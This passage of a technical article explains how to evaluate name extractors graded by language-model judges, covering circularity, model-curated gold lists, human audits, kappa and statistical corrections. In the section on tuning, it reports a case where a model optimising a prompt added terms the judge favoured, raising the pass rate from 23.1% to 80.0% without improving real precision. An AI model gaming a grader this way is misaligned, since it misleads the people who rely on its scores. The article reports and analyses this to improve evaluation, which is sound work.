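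Giving a system the whole answer key is an extreme case, as Dietz and colleagues acknowledge. Their results from a 2025 competition are closer to ordinary practice. In a track graded by AutoARGUE, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks used different tasks, so the gap between their scores does not directly measure inflation, but the judge's scores clearly no longer distinguished the methods.

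*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that changing the judge offers no lasting protection, because developers can build any new judge or panel of judges into their systems too. This is a serious problem for a public leaderboard with many competing teams. But a single team measuring its own extractor can keep one judge out of development, though that judge may still share errors with the judges used in development.

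In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz and colleagues accept the use of model judges in research under three conditions:

- Researchers have recently validated the judge against real users' judgements, and they report other kinds of measure alongside it.
- The judge has not inadvertently influenced the development of the systems, and the researchers can demonstrate that they have limited leaks and circularity.
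- The researchers have discussed, measured and addressed the judge's likely biases.

For extracted names, the second condition may be the hardest to meet. A developer who reads the judge's rejections each day and adjusts the extractor's prompt to avoid them passes the judge's preferences to the extractor, even if the finished extractor never calls the judge.

### Tuning until the score rises

Suppose an extractor expands 100 ambiguous company names, such as "Delta", and gets 60 right. The judge accepts all 60 and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, for a score of 70%. A developer then adds a rule that always chooses the most famous company. Now only 50 are right, but the judge tends to accept famous companies, so it accepts all 50 and 45 of the 50 wrong ones, and the score rises to 95%. Accuracy has fallen by 10 points, but a developer who watches only the score will keep the rule. This can happen without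 any intention to cheat, because tuning to the score favours any change that raises it, including changes that replace errors the judge catches with errors it misses.

The 10-K project includes an example of how a judge's feedback can be both useful and hard to evaluate. The category for drug and medical device approval had collected 179 low-rated assignments. An AI agent read the judge's reasons and found that about 30% of the assignments were genuine approval risks. The judge had marked them down because they concerned European or British regulators, while the category's description mentioned only the American one. The description was therefore at fault, and the filter had been discarding correct assignments.

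The agent rewrote the description and tested it on examples it had assembled itself, taking the wrong examples from the failures it had just diagnosed. The difference in average similarity between right and wrong examples roughly doubled, from 0.064 to 0.132. The new description is probably better, but the test shows only that it fits the agent's interpretation of the judge's feedback. Dolphin and colleagues do not report how many more assignments were correct afterwards.

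Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a language model that repeatedly rewrote the prompt of a contract-review system to raise its score from a judge, which compared the system's explanations with reference ones. The model found that the judge favoured certain standard terms and added an instruction to put them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change. Raising the score this way is harder when an extractor returns only names, but possible when it also gives a reason for each one.

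Wrong reference answers can do more damage. In another of Wahi's cases, a data-import bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as an error, and the optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Similarly, if a gold list wrongly gave "R. K. Smith" as an alias of Robert J. Smith, tuning against it could make the extractor ignore middle initials everywhere. Wahi's report is one practitioner's account of a few incidents, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

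A tuned system can be checked by scoring it with a second judge, but the results are mixed. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) tuned prompts for legal questions against a lenient judge and a strict one. Prompts tuned to the strict judge were more prone to overfitting and transferred less well to the lenient one. The study recommends tuning with lenient judges, but that would be risky for names, because a lenient judge may accept the wrong person with the same surname.

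*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to tune prompts and to score the answers, and its method beat a rival by 4.68 to 4.50. Its method stayed ahead when judges from other model families rescored the same answers, whichever judge was used. This is good evidence that the lead did not depend on Llama alone. However, all the judges may share some errors, and a consistent lead is little evidence that either score is accurate.

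### Reference answers that models write or curate

A gold list can also pass errors from the extractor's side to the judge. The clearest example with personal names involves a knowledge base rather than a language model. In *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard*, Bae, Kil and colleagues (2026) studied machine translation of a Korean royal journal written in classical Chinese. The system's prompt included Korean readings of names, one of which wrongly gave "Chim-yeol" for a state councillor named Sim-yeol. A gold list built from the same source would contain the same mistake, so a system that copied the wrong name would get full credit.

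Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.944 when the gold list consisted of the names already in its prompts. It scored 0.348 on names that experts had marked but the prompts did not contain. Bae and colleagues treat this gap as inflation, but most of it arose because the model had no help with the second group, who were mostly obscure people. In a fairer test, the researchers kept the same 355 names and changed only the source of the correct readings, from the knowledge base to a human translation. This changed the measured benefit of supplying names by at most 0.017 for any of four models.

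Of the supplied names, 97.8% matched the human translation, so certified mistakes like "Chim-yeol" were rare among them. The 0.944 figure is misleading mainly because it excludes names missing from the knowledge base. Software had to read those names character by character, and 31.2% of its readings differed from the human translation. A shared source is therefore most dangerous for obscure people, and evaluators are also least likely to notice mistakes about them.

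A language model that curates a gold list can remove good entries as well as keep bad ones. *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) had several models decide which automatically labelled sentences to keep in a data set of names. GPT-OSS-120B discarded 52 of the 71 sentences with personal names that human annotators kept. Other models did much better, so a data set's contents can depend heavily on which model curates it.

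Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of how well a language model curates test data, because a curator's value lies in finding the few invalid items. *ToMMeR* (2025), which detects mentions of entities, used a language model to curate its test data and asked people to check 1,200 spans of text from one collection without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 91.5% of the spans, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.449. These two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 85% agreement, because nearly all the spans were valid.

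Tang and Qu (2026) measured this directly in a study of grammar, *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. Each item was a minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one labelled acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. Tang and Qu counted a label as unsupported if half or fewer of those people chose the labelled sentence, and 19 pairs had unsupported labels. Three language models, and a panel of all three, then chose between the sentences in each pair.

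| Validator | Agreement with the majority of the other people | Unsupported labels found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Panel of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Language models and their panel | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| Approving every label | about 94.5% | 0% |

The last row is calculated from the number of unsupported labels and explains the paradox. Since 329 of the 348 labels had majority support, a validator that approved every label would agree with people about as often as the models did.

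The result needs some caution because it rests on only 19 unsupported labels. The models found roughly two to four of them and a single person found about nine, but only 16% of the pairs that person flagged were unsupported. In a larger French set with 112 unsupported labels, the gap was much smaller, with the models finding 38% to 46% and one person 50%. An unsupported label is also not always a mistake, since speakers of different dialects can disagree.

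Tang and Qu used one model's ratings to flag pairs for removal, then tested ten other language models on the English and French pairs that people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest. Removing every flagged pair raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so this kind of curation distorts claims about accuracy more than comparisons between models.

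For names, the equivalent of an unsupported label is a gold entry that identifies the wrong entity, such as Delta Air Lines for a report about Delta Holdings. A model that associates "Delta" with the airline may approve this entry, although a careful reader would reject it. The same model may flag the correct entry, Delta Holdings, as a mistake, and deleting that entry would remove a case that the extractor is also likely to get wrong.

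Suppose a correct gold list has 900 ordinary names, of which the extractor finds 90%, and 100 ambiguous ones, of which it finds 30%. Its recall is 84%. If a model deletes 50 of the ambiguous names from the list, including five that the extractor had found, recall rises to 87.9% even though the extractor hasn't changed. Tang and Qu studied grammar, so the size of the effect for names is unknown. An evaluator could measure it by planting namesake errors in a gold list that people have checked, then counting how many of those errors and how many correct entries a model flags.

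## Checking the judge against people

An evaluator can measure a judge's error rates only by comparing its verdicts with answers established some other way. For extracted names, that usually means asking people to read the source documents and decide which entity each name refers to. High agreement can easily be misleading, because most extracted names are correct and easy to match, so even a judge that accepts every name will agree with people about most of them.

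### Designing the check

A sound check of a name matcher has six steps:

1. For each extractor, sample both the names that the judge accepted and the names that it rejected.
2. Add extra ambiguous names, such as shared surnames and shortened company names, and record how many names of each kind the full list contains.
3. Shuffle the sample and remove the judge's verdict, its explanation and the name of the extractor.
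4. Give two annotators the source document and the gold list. Each decides independently which gold entity, if any, the extracted name refers to, and may answer "cannot tell".
5. Save these first labels, then have the annotators discuss their disagreements. A third person decides any that remain.
6. Report the judge's sensitivity and false acceptance rate for each extractor separately, with intervals.

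The evaluator needs the totals in the second step because sampling by verdict distorts the error rates. Extractor A from the earlier example returned 1,000 names. The judge accepted 880 of them, including 120 wrong ones, and rejected 120, of which 80 were wrong. An evaluator who checks 100 names from each group will find about 14 wrong names among the accepted ones and 67 among the rejected ones. Dividing 14 by 81 gives a false acceptance rate of 17%, but the true rate is 60%. To correct this, the evaluator has to count each accepted name in the sample as 8.8 names and each rejected name as 1.2. That gives 123 wrong names accepted and 80 rejected, for a rate of 61%. Extra ambiguous names need the same kind of weighting.

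Hiding the judge's verdict from annotators helps keep them from drifting towards it, as GPT-4.1 did when it saw an earlier label. None of the audits described below compared annotators who could see the verdict with annotators who could not, so they don't show how large this drift is for names, but hiding a column takes almost no effort. Hiding the verdict works only if the sample includes both accepted and rejected pairs, since annotators who know that every pair was accepted already know the verdict.

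### What an audit of accepted matches misses

FIRME (Zhang, Gao and Shiao, 2026) is a system that records which products and topics investors discuss. It has to match a new name, such as "Municipal Bonds", to the existing entry "Muni Bond". If simple rules fail, a language model scores possible matches from 0 to 1, and the software accepts the highest-scoring one if it reaches a threshold. Zhang, Gao and Shiao ran one audit of accepted matches only and another that also covered names without a match.

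To choose the threshold, two people each checked 100 accepted matches at each of three settings. The last two columns below show estimates, based on these checks, for all 5,610 names that the simple rules had left unmatched.

| Threshold | Names matched | Precision according to the two people | Correct matches, estimated | Wrong matches, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41.7% | 85.0% | 1,990 | 350 |
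| 0.8 | 35.5% | 94.5% | 1,880 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 17.0% | 95.5% | 910 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 adds about 350 matches, but only about 30% of them are correct. This is unsurprising, since the model is instructed to score related but distinct entities between 0.5 and 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes about 70 wrong matches but also about 970 correct ones. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.8, which looks right, although the samples are too small to establish the one-point difference in precision between 0.8 and 0.9.

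This audit can't show how many matches the system missed, because nobody checked the names it left unmatched. The second audit covered 200 new observations, matched or not, in each of four settings (two data sets, each processed by two models). Two annotators searched the earlier records themselves instead of looking only at the system's candidates, and they saw neither the system's predictions nor each other's labels. They agreed on 704 of the 800 observations (88%) and settled another 74 by discussion. A third person decided the last 22. Each annotator spent about 65 hours, or just under five minutes per observation.

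The results for exact matching show why this effort was worthwhile. In one setting, exact matching accepted 12 of the 200 observations and was right about all 12, so an audit of only the accepted matches would have given it a perfect score. But 80 observations had an earlier counterpart, and exact matching found only 15% of them. The full system accepted 64 and was right about 62, so it found 77.5% of the 80.

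For their main results, Zhang and colleagues used a procedure that needed less human review. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every accepted match, and people rechecked only the ones it marked wrong. They could overturn wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances, so their review could only raise the estimated precision. The effect seems to have been small. For the three matching methods that went through both procedures, the blinded audit found lower precision in seven of twelve comparisons and higher precision in five, and the difference was never more than 5.8 points. But the blinded audit covered only 17 to 118 accepted matches per comparison, so an inflation of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

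### How much a small audit can establish

The expert's audit of the name matcher in LeMat-Synth, described earlier, was even smaller, covering 51 pairs. The exact intervals below are calculated from the published counts and give the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| Pairs checked | Real matches | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed with high confidence | 19 of 19 | 82–100% |
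| Proposed with medium confidence | 15 of 19 | 54–94% |
| Not proposed | 4 of 13 | 9–61% |

If a matcher's true accuracy is p, its chance of getting all 19 pairs right is p¹⁹. At p = 0.82 this is still about 2.5%, so a perfect result on 19 pairs does not rule out a matcher that is wrong almost one time in five. To rule out a true accuracy below 95% by the same standard, the expert would have had to check 72 pairs and find no errors.

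The last row shows that 4 of the 13 unproposed pairs (31%) were real matches. This doesn't mean that the matcher missed 31% of all real matches. To estimate the share it missed, Lederbauer and colleagues would also need to know the total number of unproposed pairs and draw a random sample of them.

In two of the four medium-confidence errors, the matcher paired a structure made of two compounds, such as LaAlO₃/SrTiO₃, with only one of them. In the other two, it linked the gold name "Cyanine SMILES" to two different extractions. Better matching can't fix these two errors, because the human annotator's name was too vague to identify a single material.

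The matcher's errors also affect the later comparison of the four judges with the experts. The matcher roughly doubled the number of materials for which Lederbauer and colleagues could compare a judge's score with an expert's. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Judge | Linked pairs, string comparison only | Linked pairs, with matcher | Agreement, string comparison only | Agreement, with matcher |
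|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 75 | 0.378 | 0.276 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47 | 87 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48 | 93 | 0.072 | 0.126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43 | 75 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

With the matcher, Qwen and Gemini swapped third and fourth place. Claude stayed first, but its agreement fell by 0.10. The added materials may have been harder to score, or some links may have been wrong, which would mean comparing scores for two different materials. Chance could also explain both changes, because the estimates are very uncertain.

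Lederbauer and colleagues measured this uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. They resampled their data at random, with replacement, 2,000 times, recalculated the agreement each time and looked at how much it varied. They drew whole papers instead of individual materials, because materials from one paper share its writing, its chemistry and the same annotator's reading of it. Drawing materials one by one would treat them as independent evidence and make the estimates look more precise than they are.

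| Judge | Standard error, drawing papers | Standard error, drawing materials | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.149 | 0.088 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.118 | 0.100 | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.107 | 0.085 | 21% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.058 | 0.047 | 19% |

Each judge's figure is based on only 19 or 20 papers. Claude agreed best with the experts, but its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.56, so even its agreement is hard to distinguish from none. The gap between Qwen and Gemini is well within the margin of error, so the swap doesn't show which is the better judge.

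Names have the same problem. If a judge misunderstands "Delta" in one report, it may get every mention of the company in that report wrong. A common approximation for the number of independent observations in a sample of n names is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of names taken from each document and r is the correlation between errors within a document. With 200 names from 20 documents and r = 0.3, the sample is worth only about 54 independent names. Taking two names from each of 100 documents would make it worth about 154, although the annotators would have five times as many documents to read.

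### High agreement and low kappa

The human check in *ToMMeR* shows that a judge can be weak even when its rate of agreement with people is high. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, decided whether a span of text mentioned an entity at all, which is a different task from matching names. The five annotators were all computer scientists and worked from the same instructions as the judge. On general text, agreement was 91.5% but kappa was 0.449. On 600 spans of biomedical text, agreement was 78.5% and kappa was 0.239.

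To calculate kappa, let p_o be the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance alone. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published agreement rates, kappas and numbers of disagreements are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | General text | Biomedical text |
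|---|---|---|
| Person and judge both accept | 1,048 | 434 |
| Person accepts, judge rejects | 39 | 49 |
| Person rejects, judge accepts | 63 | 80 |
| Person and judge both reject | 50 | 37 |

On the general text, people accepted 1,087 of the 1,200 spans (90.6%) and the judge accepted 1,111 (92.6%). If the two had decided independently at these rates, both would have accepted 0.906 × 0.926 = 83.9% of the spans and both would have rejected 0.094 × 0.074 = 0.7%. Chance agreement is therefore 84.6%. Observed agreement is 91.5%, so kappa is (0.915 − 0.846) / (1 − 0.846) ≈ 0.45. On the biomedical text, chance agreement is about 72%.

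A judge that accepted every span would have agreed with people 90.6% of the time on general text, almost as often as GPT-4.1-mini did. On biomedical text it would have agreed 80.5% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1-mini did. Its kappa would be zero in both cases.

GPT-4.1-mini accepted 96% of the spans that people accepted in general text and 90% in biomedical text, but it also accepted 56% and 68% of the spans that people rejected. Some of those rejections may be the annotators' mistakes, especially in the biomedical text, since the annotators were not biomedical experts. People rejected few of the general spans, so correcting for the judge's leniency lowered the system's estimated precision on general text by only two points.

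Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the proportion of names that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct names and 10% of wrong ones. If half the names are correct, its kappa is 0.85. If 95% are correct, its kappa is 0.61, even though the judge is no worse. An evaluator who compares kappas for a weak extractor and a strong one could wrongly conclude that the judge is less accurate on the strong one's names. Sensitivity and the false acceptance rate don't depend on the proportion of correct names, provided the names in each set are about equally hard to judge.

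### When the annotators disagree

Dropping the names that annotators disagree about makes a system look better, because those names tend to be the hard ones. In *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature*, Sturm, Berg and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to find the names of cohorts (the groups of people that medical studies follow) in article abstracts. Two people labelled whether each of 199 abstracts named a relevant cohort. They disagreed about 23, and one person's labels had an F1 of only 0.693 when measured against the other's.

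Sturm and colleagues left out the 23 disputed abstracts and measured GPT-4o on the remaining 176, where it had a precision of 100% and an F1 of 0.870. On all 199 abstracts, its F1 was 0.821 against one person's labels and 0.648 against the other's. The published rates imply that GPT-4o found cohort names in 26 abstracts, six of them disputed. If a third person had settled those six, its precision on all 199 could have been between 77% and 100%.

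Sturm and colleagues also report the agreement between the two human annotators and conclude that GPT-4o performed within the human range. This comparison is reasonable when the task has no clear right answer, but two annotators give only a rough estimate of that range. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a formal decision rule that requires at least three annotators.

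The test sets one annotator aside and uses the others as the reference. It calculates the share of items on which the judge agrees with the others at least as well as the excluded annotator does, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the time and money a model saves. The test repeats this for each annotator, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

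The rule is a clear way to decide whether a model can stand in for one more annotator, but for names it can be too easy to pass. Suppose three annotators agree about all 200 names in a sample, accepting 190 and rejecting 10. A judge that accepts everything does at least as well as each annotator on 95% of the names, while each annotator does at least as well as the judge on 100%. If ε is 0.1, the judge's 95% only has to be significantly above 90%. It is, so the judge beats all three annotators and passes, despite a false acceptance rate of 100%. An evaluator can avoid this by running the test on a sample with many wrong and ambiguous names, where such a judge would fail.

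### Checks that need no new labels

Deliberately mismatched pairs are an easy way to test whether a matcher accepts almost anything. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used a small model to decide whether an error reported by a judge was the same as an error people had marked in a text. They tested this matcher by pairing reported errors with marked errors from different texts, so that any match was almost certainly wrong. The matcher accepted 0 of 298 such pairs from a collection of news summaries and 3 of 300 from a collection of answers based on retrieved documents.

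The mismatch test rules out a matcher that accepts any plausible-looking complaint, but it can't detect one that is too lenient about near misses. Kumar and colleagues had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeat the matching on real pairs. The two models gave similar results for the retrieved-document answers, but for the news summaries, when the judge had not seen the source article, the original matcher accepted 96% of pairs and Claude accepted 75%. The original matcher had made no errors on the mismatch test for that collection. No person checked the disputed pairs, so it is unclear which model was more accurate.

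For names, a random mismatch might pair "Delta Air Lines" with Robert J. Smith, which any matcher would reject. A harder version would pair each name with the most similar gold name for a different entity, such as "Bob Smith" with Robert K. Smith when the document refers to Robert J. Smith. Unlike random mismatches, these pairs need someone to confirm that the two entities are different. Neither kind of mismatched pair can reveal missed aliases, because none of the pairs should match.

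Published rankings of judges are also a poor substitute for a new check, because a model's rank can vary widely between benchmarks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on three benchmarks in which a judge chooses the better of two answers. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge in *Return or Revise?*, came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. By the published kappas, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

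Some of this movement is noise, since the kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.376 and 0.511 and neighbouring judges are often nearly tied. But the differences on JudgeBench are too large to dismiss as noise. Llama and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar kappas on MT-Bench (0.465 and 0.489) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.283 and 0.875). None of the benchmarks tests name matching, so a high rank on any of them is weak evidence that a judge can distinguish between people with the same surname.

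Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that can't fully explain it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 84.9%, which would give a kappa of 0.77 if chance agreement were one third, but its reported kappa was 0.511. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so the two probably describe different sets of items.

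Asking a judge the same question several times cannot replace human labels. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability (0.992) of the models that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, but it also had the strongest bias towards an answer's position in the prompt. It chose the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected without bias. Norman and colleagues recommend presenting every pair in both orders, and an evaluator can do the same with a name matcher by swapping the extracted name and the gold name. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, but the judge can also give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

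## Estimating true accuracy from judged accuracy

An evaluator can use human labels for some of the names to correct the judge's score for the rest. One method measures the judge's error rates and uses them to calculate the true precision from the judged precision. Another measures the average gap between the judge's labels and people's labels on a random sample and subtracts it from the judged precision. Both can recover the true precision even when the judge shares many of the extractor's errors, but only if the labelled names come from that extractor.

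### Inverting the judge's error rates

Judged precision is q = a·s + (1 − a)·f, where a is the true precision, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false acceptance rate. Solving for a gives

a = (q − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. For extractor A from the earlier example, with q = 0.88, s = 0.95 and f = 0.60, the estimate is 0.28/0.35 = 0.80, which matches its true accuracy.

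The method treats people's labels as the truth and requires a judge that accepts correct names more often than wrong ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) specifies that the standard interval also needs s and f to be measured on a separate sample from the names being scored. The most demanding assumption is that s and f are the same in both samples, though the precision may differ. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the estimator stayed unbiased when the true accuracy was 50% in the scored data and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. But an evaluator who applies s and f measured on one extractor's names to another's is assuming that the judge's verdict depends only on whether a name is correct, and therefore that there is no circularity.

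Suppose the judge alone scores N names, and people label m₁ correct names and m₀ wrong ones to measure s and f. An approximate 95% interval is

a ± 1.96 · √[q(1 − q)/N + a²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − a)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f).

If extractor A returns 1,200 names and people label a random sample of 200, they should find about 160 correct and 40 wrong. The interval then runs from 67% to 93%, which is wide because dividing by s − f, here 0.35, nearly triples the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues adjust the formula for small samples by adding a few imaginary verdicts to each count and shifting the centre slightly, which here gives 68% to 93%.

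### Error rates borrowed from another extractor

Now suppose the evaluator has measured the judge only on extractor B, where f is 0.10, and uses that rate for both extractors.

| | True precision | Judged precision | Corrected with its own rates | Corrected with B's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor A | 80.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% | 91.8% |
| Extractor B | 84.0% | 81.4% | 84.0% | 84.0% |

Correcting A's score with B's rates gives an estimate that is 11.8 points too high, compared with 8 points too high without any correction. A judge with B's rates would underrate any extractor whose precision is above 67%, so the formula raises A's score when it should lower it.

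Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, both derive the size of this error. If s and f are the judge's real rates for an extractor and s₀ and f₀ are the borrowed ones, then with large samples the estimate is off by

[a·(s − s₀) + (1 − a)·(f − f₀)] / (s₀ − f₀).

For extractor A this is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.85 = 0.118.

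Correcting two extractors' scores with the same borrowed rates also cannot fix a wrong ranking. The difference between their corrected scores is the difference between their judged scores divided by s₀ − f₀, so the order stays the same and the gap grows. In the table, A's false lead over B increases from 6.6 points to 7.8.

Fiedler found the same failure in real data. Mistral Large, one of two judges, read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions and decided whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Qwen widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable,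 because the judge was instructed to reject correct answers reached by bad reasoning, but their effect on the correction is the same whether or not they were.

Using each model's own rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. For Gemma's answers, s − f was only 0.09, so the judge could hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and no correction based on its error rates could be precise.

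Error rates measured on one extractor may not apply to another, even if the judge doesn't know which extractor it is judging. Ameur and colleagues assume a judge whose verdict depends only on the content of an agent's work and whether the agent succeeded, but its average error rates still differ between agents because they produce different kinds of work. In 250 runs of a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, a correction using a single set of average rates, known exactly, never recovered the true ranking, and its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. Similarly, if extractor A's wrong names are mostly namesakes and B's are mostly stray words such as "Monday", the judge will have a higher f for A.

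An evaluator could try to measure the error rates separately for each kind of name, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided their tasks into 48 types and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. With 600 labels, the qualifying types covered only 21% of the agents' work, and with 4,800 they still covered only 80%.

The evaluator therefore needs labelled names for each pair of extractor and judge, and has to measure the rates again when either one changes. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and the difference between models in s − f. A difference close to zero is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the intervals for the difference in s − f included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma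 8.9 points behind with Mistral as the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't need the judge's error rates. The evaluator takes the judge's average verdict on the N names that only the judge has checked, then adds the average difference between people and the judge on n labelled names:

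a = mean of J over N names + mean of (Y − J) over n names.

Here J is 1 if the judge accepts a name, and Y is 1 if people find it correct. On a random sample of extractor A's names, the judge accepts 12% that are wrong and rejects 4% that are correct, so the average difference is −0.08 and the estimate is 0.88 − 0.08 = 0.80. If v₁ is the variance of Y − J and v₂ the variance of J, the 95% interval is

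a ± 1.96 · √(v₁/n + v₂/N).

The method makes no assumption about how accurate the judge is or whose errors it shares. It does require the labelled names to come from the same population as the rest, which in practice means labelling a random sample of this extractor's output. The evaluator must also settle on the judge, including its prompt, before using the labels. If the prompt has been tuned on the same names, the judge will look more accurate on them than on the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data in this way makes the intervals too narrow. The formula also treats names as independent, so an evaluator who takes several names from each document should bootstrap over documents instead.

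A sample that deliberately includes extra rejected names needs weighting here too. In the earlier audit of 100 accepted and 100 rejected names from extractor A, about 13.6% of the accepted names were wrong and 33.3% of the rejected ones were correct, so the estimated accuracy is 0.88 − 0.88 × 0.136 + 0.12 × 0.333 = 0.80. Ameur and colleagues use a more general version that weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. In their four-agent benchmark, this kind of random audit kept the largest bias below 0.003, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

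The evaluator should also decide in advance how many names people will check. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 items each, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every item. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the audits. An interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but it was wider.

An inaccurate judge can make the basic method's estimate less precise than one based on people's labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight, which is close to zero if they are uninformative. The table applies the large-sample formulas to an extractor with a true precision of 80%. People label 200 randomly chosen names, and only the judge checks another 1,000. In both columns the judge accepts 95% of correct names.

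| Method | Margin of error if f = 0.60 | Margin of error if f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±13.0 points | ±4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 points | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 points | ±3.7 points |

When the judge shares many errors with the extractor, two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the judge, and the third, PPI++, does better by less than half a point. The corrections remove the bias caused by shared errors, but they can't supply information missing from the judge's verdicts.

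PPI++ was also the most reliable method in Fiedler's comparisons. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. All four used the same random split of the questions, so the errors may have come from an unlucky split.

### The corrected precision of ToMMeR

The human check of text spans in *ToMMeR*, described earlier, also supplied the labels for a prediction-powered correction of the system's precision.

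| | General text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Judged precision | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| Spans labelled by people | 1,200 | 600 |
| Judge accepts, person rejects | 63 | 80 |
| Judge rejects, person accepts | 39 | 49 |
| Correction | −24/1,200 = −2.0 points | −31/600 = −5.2 points |
| Corrected precision | 90.8% | 87.1% |
| 95% lower bound | 89.4% | 84.0% |

The paper's text gives the raw biomedical figure as 90.3%, but its table gives 92.3%. Only the table's figure is consistent with a corrected precision of 87.1%.

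The result for general text looks sound. The judge accepted 92.6% of the labelled spans, almost the same as its overall rate, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a similar estimate of 91.1%.

The biomedical result of 87.1% is less convincing. The judge accepted 85.7% of the labelled spans, against 92.3% overall, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample of 600. The labelled spans may have come from a wider pool of candidates than the spans behind the 92.3%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives an impossible precision of 111%, which is another sign that the two sets don't match. Weighting the accepted and rejected spans to match the overall acceptance rate gives about 82%, so 87.1% may be several points too high.

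The annotators' lack of biomedical expertise is a separate problem, because the correction replaces the judge's errors with theirs. If they wrongly rejected 5% of the spans and made no other mistakes, the corrected figure would be 5 points too low, and labelling more spans would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. If the judge and the annotators make the same mistake, the correction doesn't remove it, because the method measures only their disagreements.

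Neither correction measures missed entities, because both use only the names the extractor returned. If extractor A returns 1,000 names and its corrected precision is 80%, about 800 of them are correct. If these 800 are all different entities, recall is about 80% when the documents contain 1,000 entities and 50% when they contain 1,600. To estimate recall, people have to read a random sample of the documents and list every entity in them.

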